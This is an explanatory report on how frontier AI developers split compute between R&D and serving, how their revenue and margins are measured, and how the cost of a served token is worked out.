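# From training frontier models to selling their use: the economics of AI inference and applications, and what they mean for safety

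## How does an AI company turn computing power into revenue?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called parameters. A company that sells such a model needs computing power first to find good values for the parameters, and then to run the model each time someone uses it. Largely the same chips and data centres do both, so a company can move capacity from one use to the other, and outsiders find it hard to tell how much goes to each.

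Training is the computation that sets or adjusts a model's parameters. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, which may go to a customer, to the company's own staff or back into training. Serving, the inference a company does for users and customers, is the part that earns money directly.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces a few characters long, and companies usually charge by the token. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bills most of its usage-based sales by the token, and that the industry has no common definition of a token. Oil producers in the United States must report output, average price and average cost under shared definitions, but AI companies don't have to, so prices per token are not exactly comparable between companies.

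### From experiment to replacement

Work on a model starts well before the run that produces it. Researchers test ideas on small models, generate synthetic data (training text that other models write) and train some models that the company never releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending on AI, also mentions "derisking runs", experiments that prepare for the big run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, distinguish R&D compute from the final training run. R&D compute is all the computing power that goes into developing models, including failures. The final training run produces the released model and usually uses less than half of the total. When people quote the cost of training a famous model, they often mean the final run alone, so the figure understates what the developer spent on developing it.

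The final run begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token across a huge fixed body of text. After each batch, the software measures the errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the software strengthens the behavior that worked. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report finds that improvements now come increasingly from post-training.

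After release, the developer runs the model for customers. The development cost is sunk, but every request uses more computing power, so the cost of running the model grows with use. Then a better model arrives, from the same company or a rival, and customers switch to it. In an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel guessed offhand that a developer that stopped training would have about two months of profit before its margins disappeared. His guess gives a rough idea of how short a commercial life the speakers had in mind.

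### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Pre-training uses existing text, but reinforcement learning uses inference to generate much of its own training material. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. The current model receives a batch of tasks and writes several attempts at each. A checker or a second model scores the attempts, and the software uses the scores to update the model's parameters. The updated model then writes the next batch of attempts. Old attempts become less useful as the model changes, so the developer has to keep paying for new ones.

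A small example shows why one attempt per task is not enough. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation (plus a tiny constant, to avoid dividing by zero). The right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the update makes the model more likely to write the right attempt and less likely to write the wrong ones. If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every value is zero, and the model learns nothing from the four attempts the developer paid for.

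*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes a batch of about 8,000 attempts per training step as typical for a 32-billion-parameter model, a small model by frontier standards. Generating one step's attempts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model of that size, according to *SortedRL* (2026).

Gholipour and colleagues collect earlier measurements in which generation, the inference part of reinforcement learning, took roughly 70%, 85% and, for tasks with long outputs, over 90% of each step's time. In their own tests, it took 49%, rising to 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. The shares differ largely because the answers differ in length. These figures come from setups where the update waits for all the attempts to finish, and time is only a rough guide to cost.

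The same kind of software generates attempts during training and answers customers, and both tasks are limited by how fast chips can fetch data from memory. But a customer can have an answer as soon as it is ready, whereas a training step that waits for every attempt takes as long as the slowest one. The calculations behind the attempts must also closely match those of the training software, or the update goes wrong. "Inference" in the general sense therefore includes a good deal of model development. Because a chip generating text may be earning revenue or helping to train the next model, "serving" is a safer term for the commercial side.

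### Where one customer's dollar goes

In an example with invented proportions, a lawyer pays a dollar for a tool that drafts contracts. The seller is an application company, which builds its product on models it mostly did not train from scratch. It spends 50 cents of the dollar on tokens from a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. The developer spends a third of what it receives on serving and another third on R&D compute, so about 33 cents reaches the cloud company that rents out the computing power. Real payments follow the same route, and the cloud company receives the developer's spending on research as well as on serving.

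The cloud company in turn pays for buildings, power and, above all, machines. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, its operating cost at $0.9 billion a year, and servers' share of the total cost of ownership at 60%. If the cloud company sold at cost, about 20 cents of the lawyer's dollar would pay for servers. Part of that goes to the chip designer, which pays its own suppliers. Memory alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips.

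The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) observes that the largest technology firms operate in most layers of this chain, both selling to others and building for themselves. Chip makers tend to specialise, and OpenAI and Anthropic lead in models but sell little in computing power or cloud services. Strauss and O'Reilly describe Anthropic as dealing with firms that finance it, sell it computing power and distribute its models to their own customers. Money that one of these firms invests in Anthropic can therefore return to that firm as payment for computing power. Investors and lenders fund the industry alongside customers. Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, an investor's map of the industry, traces venture capital, corporate bonds and private credit through the developers and clouds to the hardware makers.

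Who pays for the equipment also varies. In the older arrangement, the cloud partner buys and installs the chips and other equipment, and the developer pays to use them. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts this equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. (This is higher than Epoch AI's figure because it covers more than servers and is not a share of lifetime cost.) In some cases, Anthropic has begun to buy the chips itself and put them in centres that others operate. This ties up more of its own capital and changes when the cost appears in its accounts, because companies spread the cost of equipment over several years.

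Either way, the developer commits to capacity early. Anthropic typically contracts for it 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that leases aircraft and starts paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it fills them.

### Ways of charging

Most people encounter these products through a subscription, which charges a fixed monthly fee. This makes revenue predictable, but costs vary because a heavy user can consume far more computing power than a light one for the same fee. Charging by the token removes that mismatch because revenue rises with use, and it suits software companies whose programs send requests automatically. Large organisations often negotiate an enterprise contract, which may combine a fee per employee with a commitment to buy a certain volume. Under an advertising model, advertisers cover the cost of serving users, who pay nothing.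 Epoch AI's overview of Chinese AI firms also lists licensing fees and indirect income, where the model brings business to a firm's cloud or advertising arm.

When a developer sells through a cloud provider, the two share the revenue, which makes developers' accounts harder to compare. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud provider keeps $20 and serving costs $30. A developer that treats itself as the seller records $100 of revenue and counts the provider's $20 as a cost. If it treats the provider as the seller, it records a net $80. Either way it has $50 left, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product, is 50% in the first case and 62.5% in the second. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) advised investors to use the net figure, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses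 $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) warned that Anthropic and OpenAI may not measure revenue in the same way.

### A simple income statement

Epoch AI sorts AI companies' expenses into R&D compute, other computing power (mostly inference for customers), staff and everything else. Amodei offered Patel a toy model that fits these categories. A company pays $100 billion a year for computing power and plans to use half for training and half for serving customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue. The first column below uses those figures, plus invented sums for staff and marketing. In the other two columns, the company has bought the same computing power but misjudged demand.

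| $ billion, illustrative | Demand as planned | Demand too low | Demand too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 150 | 90 | 210 |
| Serving cost | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Gross profit | 100 | 60 | 140 |
| R&D compute | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Staff | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Marketing and other | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Operating profit | 25 | −35 | 85 |
| Gross margin | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Operating margin | 17% | −39% | 40% |

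Operating margin is the share of revenue left after the company has also paid for research, staff and marketing. In the table, it ranges from a heavy loss to a large profit while the gross margin stays the same. As Amodei argued, the company chooses its total computing power in advance, demand determines how much goes to serving customers, and research gets the rest. A year of high profit may just mean that customer demand left less computing power for research.

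Some published ratios can be mistaken for a gross margin. Anthropic reports "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by the cost of computing power, but Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, points out that this cost covers more than serving customers. In the first column the ratio would be 1.5, and the gross margin of 67% can't be calculated from that alone. Nor can the serving cost be read from a cloud bill. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's accounts for 2025 spread its payments to Microsoft over research, cost of revenue, marketing and administration.

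Net profit can also mislead. Investors sometimes lend a young company money that will later turn into shares. If the company's value then rises, accounting rules record a loss on those loans, even though no cash leaves the company. "Adjusted" operating figures leave out this loss and certain other costs, such as employee pay in shares.

Run-rate revenue needs the most care because fast-growing companies quote it so often. Companies calculate it by scaling up a recent month or quarter to a full year. A company that earns $100 million in January and grows 10% a month earns $285 million in December. Its run-rate is then $3.4 billion, but its revenue for the year is only $2.1 billion. Both figures are correct, but the run-rate assumes twelve months at December's level, which the company has not yet had. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* sensibly divides the run-rate by twelve to recover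 the monthly figure. Even the monthly figures may not be comparable between companies because, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* explains, some scale up recent revenue and others recent bookings, meaning orders that customers have signed.

### Two versions of the shift

The strong version of the claim that AI companies are moving from training to serving is that they will stop pursuing larger training runs because selling the use of their existing models is more profitable. A weaker version is only that a growing share of computing power and effort goes to serving and products. BOND, an investment firm, made the weaker claim in 2025, when it said that training costs keep rising while a growing share of total spending shifts to inference.

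R&D's share of computing power can fall while the amount it receives grows. A company that gives R&D 60 of its 100 units might grow to 300 units and give R&D 40% of them. R&D's share would fall by a third, but its computing power would double, from 60 units to 120. Evidence for the weak form therefore doesn't support the strong form, and may count against it. Dylan Patel, who analyses the chip industry, argues that developers now earn much more from serving models than the capacity costs them, and that they can spend the surplus on training.

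Amodei argues against the strong form on competitive grounds. A company that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers, while one that only trained new models would have no revenue and so could not raise money or sign contracts for next year's capacity. He thinks diminishing returns keep the best balance away from either extreme. Raising training's share of capacity from 50% to 70% multiplies training compute by 1.4. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, that gives only about 15% of the gain from a tenfold increase, and the money might be better spent on serving or on hiring engineers.

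Dwarkesh Patel disagreed, arguing that if progress is fast and a rival is buying more computing power, a developer should put more than half of its own into research and forgo the profit. He also thought that spending could never level off, because margins last only as long as a developer stays ahead. Amodei expects that it will, because computing power cannot keep tripling every year in an economy that grows far more slowly. Developers would then keep training new models but stop pursuing ever larger runs, spending roughly the same on each model as on the last. This is the closest his account comes to the strong form. Amodei sells both the models and shares in the company that makes them, and he called his numbers stylised, but the argument does not depend on the exact figures.

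The weak form is easier to test, but a short-term change can mislead. A company buys capacity before demand determines how it is split, so the share used for inference can jump in a single year if the company underestimated demand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a higher share in 2024. That change could be the start of a trend or the result of a forecasting error.

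## Has computing power really moved from training to serving?

Computing power has partly moved from training to serving at OpenAI, where inference rose from about a quarter of the computing budget in 2024 to about half in 2025. The company's spending on R&D compute also rose, from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, but more slowly than its spending on inference. Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, still spent more on R&D compute than on inference in 2025. The higher figures in the press, which give inference 55% or 70% of the total, describe whole markets rather than individual developers.

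### Where the figures come from

Most of the evidence on single companies comes from Epoch AI, and some of it is much more reliable than the rest. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that investors had received that September. These listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (often rounded to $2 billion) and $1 billion for research. The research figure was only one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the figure to estimate what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. It then added research to training, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them, and arrived at $5 billion of R&D compute. Assuming three years would have given $6 billion. The documents also included a forecast for the last quarter of 2024. Still, the inference figure is plausible, because $1.8 billion would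 leave a margin of about 50% on OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion that year.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 spending on R&D compute at about $8 billion, roughly half of the reported $16.3 billion it spent on computing power that year.

Epoch AI partly deduced its estimate for Anthropic in 2025 from reported financial figures. It took the R&D figure, $4.1 billion, from a press report. The same report gave a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, so delivering the product cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI counts all of that as spending on inference, so the true figure is lower if some of it paid for other things, such as customer support. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are the most reliable because both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, but these figures cover less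 than a full year.

The two market figures are forecasts, both reported in *Token工厂崛起，谁在赚钱？* (王, 2026). The research firm Gartner expects customers to spend $23.3 billion on rented AI infrastructure for inference in 2026, against $19.0 billion for training. That would be the first year in which spending on inference exceeded spending on training, and Gartner expects inference's share to reach 59% in 2027. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, expects inference to make up 70.5% of the AI computing load in 2026.

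| Who and when | What the figure measures | R&D or training | Inference | Inference share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending on rented computing power | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Spending on rented computing power | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Spending, partly worked out from gross margin | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Epoch AI |
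| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Spending in published accounts | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | Spending in published accounts | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Epoch AI |
| Gartner, 2026 forecast | World spending on rented AI infrastructure | $19.0 billion | $23.3 billion | 55% | 王 |
| CAICT, 2026 forecast | AI computing load | – | – | 70.5% | 王 |

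The inference shares in the company rows partly reflect how many customers each company had. Z.ai took in $27 million in the first half of 2025 and MiniMax $53 million in nine months, so neither had much demand to serve. A young company's low share may only mean that it has few customers so far.

Google is missing from the table because it publishes no such split. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used between a third and two-thirds of Google's AI computing power in 2025, including inference for its models. It also cites the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which attributed roughly 40% of Google's capacity to DeepMind's training alone. If DeepMind's total was near the middle of Epoch AI's range, serving would be a fairly small part of that total. But Epoch AI says its estimate involves significant guesswork, and SemiAnalysis may have used a different definition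 for its 40% figure.

### Why the figures disagree

The largest difference is between measuring one company and measuring the whole market. Most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. A bank that runs a fraud detector, or a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), needs a lot of inference and may train very little. Meta devotes perhaps half of its AI computing power to systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Because of such uses, inference can be the larger part of the whole market even while every frontier developer still spends more on R&D than on inference.

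Gartner's forecast covers a narrower market than its wording suggests. It counts only "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing power that customers rent, so it leaves out the chips that Google and Meta own and use themselves. Its total for training and inference is $42.3 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, and it rents nearly all of that computing power. Either the category excludes most of what frontier developers rent or the forecast is far too low. In both cases, the 55% is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic divides its capacity.

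A dollar also buys more computing for some companies than for others. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind pays less than half as much per unit of computing as a company that rents Nvidia chips, because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025, but OpenAI estimates that Anthropic ended the year with about three-quarters as much data-centre capacity as OpenAI, measured in electrical power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips, or OpenAI's estimate may be wrong.

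Counting arithmetic operations instead of dollars also tends to understate inference's share of spending. Chips usually reach a smaller fraction of their peak speed in inference than in training, because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. Suppose a company gives half its chips to each, and the training chips run at 30% of peak speed while the inference chips run at 10%. The company then spends half its money on inference, but training performs three-quarters of the operations. Peak speed is a poor guide to serving capacity for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 finding that capacity for running agents (models that work through tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. CAICT's 70.5% is a share of load, not of money. An analyst whom 王 interviewed similarly describes tokens as primarily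 a measure of workload, not a financial one.

When customers use Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic pays for the computing power and records all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's products that used its models, and Microsoft paid for the chips. Epoch AI's estimates for the two companies follow each company's own practice, so they are not quite comparable.

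The OpenAI and Anthropic figures can be put on roughly the same basis. Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft's inference with OpenAI's models needed up to 25% as much capacity as OpenAI's own fleet. If that fleet is 100 units, half of them used for inference, adding 25 units of inference raises its share from 50% to 60%. For Anthropic, inference through other companies' clouds was about 10% of all its computing power, and excluding it lowers inference from 40% to about 33%. The accounting rule can therefore change either company's split by up to 10 percentage points, about as much as the gap between their published splits.

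Free users create a similar problem, because a company might record the cost of serving them as marketing. If it spends $10 on R&D compute, $6 on serving paying customers and $4 on serving free users, inference is 50% of its computing bill with the free users and 38% without them. An estimate that starts from gross margin, like the one for Anthropic, would miss any serving cost recorded elsewhere in the accounts. For Anthropic, the missing amount is probably small, because the $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion add up to $6.8 billion, the reported total for its cloud spending that year. But that total may be based on the same figures, in which case the match isn't evidence that little is missing.

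AI companies also run a great deal of inference for themselves. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that they regularly publish how they use their chips. It classifies evaluations, a company's own coding agents and the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning as internal inference. Under the proposal, any of this work that helps make models more capable counts towards capabilities R&D.

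The definition of "inference" can determine whether it appears to take most of a developer's computing power. A developer with 100 units of computing power might use 30 to serve customers, 20 to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, 10 for internal agents and evaluations, and 40 for the rest of its R&D. Inference's share is 60% if the term means any running of a model, but 30% if it means only serving customers. Both figures are accurate, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which definition the source used.

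Some computing power doesn't fit neatly into either training or serving. When a company trains on its customers' conversations, the same computation has served a customer and produced training data. Dean and Larsen would report that computation as a separate part of serving. They would also report idle machines separately, including spares and new equipment that isn't running yet. Anyone breaking down spending has to assign the cost of idle machines to some category, and a company that has just taken delivery of a large data centre may have many of them.

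### How small a part the final training run is

"Training" is as ambiguous as "inference", because it can mean all R&D compute or only the final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs used 9.6% of R&D compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

Their method has two halves. The first is the company's spending on R&D compute over a year, which they took from the press-based estimate for OpenAI and from the listing documents for the other two. The second is the cost of the final runs for models released in a period that starts and ends one quarter later, since a company spends the money some months before a model comes out. For most models they estimated the number of arithmetic operations in the run and converted it to dollars:

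cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. The chip-hours a run needs equal its total operations divided by the product of the chip's peak speed per second, the utilisation and 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour. Nvidia's H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations on H800s needs about 3.4 million chip-hours, which cost about $6.7 million at $2 an hour. If utilisation were half as high, the cost would double.

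Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 than about the number of computing operations, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the run at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2, the cost is about $350 million. That would be most of the roughly $500 million Epoch AI estimates for all of OpenAI's final training runs in the period, so the 9.6% depends heavily on one model that OpenAI has published little about.

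The other two estimates also have weaknesses. To account for uncertainty, Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of utilisation, price and, where a developer had disclosed too little, the number of operations. MiniMax's result still depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training run may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the R&D spent on those models remains in the total. Z.ai's accounts show only the R&D computing power it bought from others. Including its own machines would raise the total and lower the final runs' share.

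Two of the figures are also inconsistent. The main text assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, while the appendix gives 1% to 10%, and lower utilisation means a higher cost. MiniMax's R&D compute appears as $141 million for four quarters, but Epoch AI's separate breakdown gives $142 million for the last three of them. The MiniMax discrepancy probably matters little, but the utilisation one could matter more for models that received a lot of reinforcement learning. Neither seems likely to turn a minority into a majority.

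All these shares are of spending, and final runs' share of the operations can be higher. Experiments often fail, sit idle or run inefficiently, whereas engineers work hard to keep the chips busy during a final run. If final runs account for 10% of spending and run at 30% utilisation, while everything else runs at 15%, final runs perform about 18% of the operations.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger share of their R&D compute for final training runs, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere and skip some of the experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. They draw no firm conclusion because the comparison covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

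Whether serving has overtaken training depends on what counts as training. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference and about $0.5 billion on final training runs, so inference spending was almost four times as large. But it was little more than a third of what OpenAI spent on all R&D compute.

### Share and level

If total computing power triples while R&D's share falls from 70% to 50%, the computing power used for R&D still more than doubles, from 0.7 to 1.5 times the original total. In general, R&D computing power grows by a factor equal to the total's growth factor times R&D's new share divided by its old share. If the total triples, R&D's share would have to fall from 70% to below about 23% for R&D to receive less computing power than it did at the start.

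A tripling within a year is close to the recent growth rate. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. OpenAI's capacity, measured in electrical power, rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and 2025 follows the same pattern. R&D's share fell from about 74% to about 49%, but total spending grew 2.4-fold, so spending on R&D compute still rose by about 60%, while spending on inference grew about 4.6-fold. R&D's growth looks larger when measured in chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet had the computing power of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If each December's fleet was split the same way as that year's spending, R&D's portion roughly tripled,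 from about 290,000 to 870,000. Computing power grew more than spending partly because newer chips do more per dollar, and partly because a December fleet includes all the chips added that year, while the year's spending covers many of them for only part of the year.

The newest split of OpenAI's compute spending between R&D and serving, published in September 2026, covers 2025. The company has committed about $50 billion for 2026, so R&D compute would fall below its 2025 level of $8 billion only if its share dropped below about 16%. A drop that large within a year is possible, but there is no sign of one in the earlier figures.

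Companies can increase R&D compute without making larger training runs. If final runs take a tenth of R&D compute, a developer could double its R&D compute and keep its largest run the same size by putting all the extra capacity into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning on smaller models. The spending figures are evidence against the idea that serving is depriving development of compute, but we would need data on the runs themselves to tell whether the largest ones have stopped growing.

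### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026. The prospectus was a chance to replace estimates with company accounts, but the spending figures reported from it do not separate training from serving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a single amount for the first half of 2026, which is already more than Anthropic's reported cloud spending for all of 2025.

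钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing power and infrastructure at $9.9 billion, which is also a combined figure. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) compares this with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, but no split between R&D and serving is available. At the 2025 rate, R&D compute would have cost about $3.1 billion over nine months, or 16% of the $18.8 billion. So R&D compute spending has fallen below the 2025 rate only if serving and other infrastructure took more than 84% of the total, compared with about 40% for inference in 2025.

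In the third quarter, the cost of computing power and infrastructure rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. Dina (2026) also highlights this rise in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. According to 钛媒体, the $9.9 billion includes $5 billion of short-term commitments, which cost considerably more than the same capacity under contracts lasting several years. If the short-term price were double (an invented figure), that $5 billion would buy only what $2.5 billion buys under a long contract, and Anthropic's computing power would have grown much less than its bill. The figures also don't show why Anthropic needed capacity at short notice, which could have been because of a rush of customers or a decision to do more research.

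Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of computing power as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development, and includes a snapshot of its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20, and AI-driven research and development took about 12%. These are shares of R&D compute only, so they don't show how Anthropic splits its computing power between R&D and serving. That week may also have been unusual, for example if a large training run fell in it.

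Dean and Larsen propose a more demanding scheme, in which companies would log every workload, publish a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. The scheme is designed to verify a slowdown in AI development, and a slowdown would give companies a reason to misreport. A developer that had promised to do less research could label research as something else or run it on computing power it doesn't log. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would be too weak against such tactics, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

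## What does it cost to serve a token, and why do bills rise while prices fall?

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, while OpenAI's spending on computing power has grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. Customers are using far more tokens, many of them through agents that reread a long transcript at every step. Many customers also move to each new model, which costs more than staying at the older level of performance after its price has fallen.

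### From prompt to answer

A server handles a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. For each token it calculates keys and values, which are numbers it will use when processing later tokens, and the server stores them in the "KV cache". In the second, decoding, the model writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chips must run the model again for every token, and each run adds a little to the cache.

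Both stages involve arithmetic and fetching data from memory. Chips can do both at once, so each stage takes roughly as long as the slower task. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model's parameters, about a trillion of them, fill 500 gigabytes. The rack can fetch 576 terabytes a second, so it takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read them all once. During prefill, one reading is enough for thousands of prompt tokens, and the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. During decoding, the chips must read the parameters again for each new token, along with the user's cache, and have little arithmetic to do. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, therefore limits how fast they generate text.

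Nvidia's H200 chip gives some evidence of this limit. It has the same processor as the older H100 but more and faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the investment firm Wing, reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much output with a 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the gain may come from the memory's size rather than its speed, because a larger memory leaves room for more users at once.

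Serving users together, or batching, makes better use of each reading, because the chips can read the parameters once and produce the next token for everyone in the batch. In Epoch AI's example, each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. For a batch of B users, fetching data takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds and arithmetic takes 1.5B. The 869 is the time needed to read the parameters a thousand times, which all the users share. The 0.5B is mostly for reading their caches, which they can't share. The two totals are equal at about 869 users, and beyond that point a larger batch no longer raises the rack's output. (The article gives two values for the arithmetic in decoding, and the lower one would move the crossover to about 1,090 users.)

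The rack's output determines the cost of a token:

cost per million tokens = hourly chip price ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

At an illustrative $2.50 an hour, a chip that produces 1,000 tokens a second costs $0.69 per million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the cost is $6.94. Both figures assume the chip is always busy, and they double if it sits idle half the time.

The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's rack, with each of the 72 chips at $2.50 an hour, or $180 for the rack.

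| Users served together | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the rack | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,088 | 109,000 | $0.46 |
| 400 | 935 | 374,000 | $0.13 |
| 870 | 766 | 667,000 | $0.075 |
| 1,740 | 383 | 667,000 | $0.075 |

Serving 870 users at once instead of 100 cuts the cost per token about sixfold but slows each user's output by 30%. Doubling the number of users from there halves each user's speed without lowering the cost per token any further. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes the same trade-off in a public hardware test, where chips produce the most tokens when they serve many users at once.

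Real racks are slower than the table suggests. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs, the best fit had chips running at 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, plus a 5-millisecond delay at every step. Reading the parameters then takes about 2.9 milliseconds and a whole step at least 7.9, which limits each user to about 127 tokens a second without further tricks. Epoch AI's final estimate for the rack is 400,000 tokens a second, or about 12.5 cents per million at $180 an hour. Moonshot charges $4.00 per million output tokens for the same model, about 32 times as much, and also charges for the prompt. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, Moonshot's servers must be far less productive than the rack in the example, perhaps because they use older chips, process longer prompts or sit idle some of the time.

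One of those further tricks is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses in a single run. According to Epoch AI, it triples the output of the decoding stage but raises total output only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't speed up prefill. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) reports a much bigger saving. In a test that required 150 tokens a second for each user, a version of the technique cut the cost on newer Nvidia chips from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. Without speculation, the chips can probably reach that speed only with very small batches, so the technique saves most for customers who want fast answers.

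Long prompts make every output token more expensive. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the batch size at which output stops rising falls from 869 users to 130. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. By that estimate, an output token uses about 40 times as much capacity after a 128,000-token prompt as after an 8,000-token one.

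### What fell 13-fold

Better chips and software make tokens from a given model cheaper. The price of a given level of performance falls even faster, because small new models can do what only large ones could before. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked that price on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. They measured the cost per question instead of the price per token, so a model with cheap tokens did not count as cheap if it needed too many of them.

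In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 80-fold fall per year. The average fall across all the benchmarks was much slower, at 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original price after a year. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games benchmarks and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

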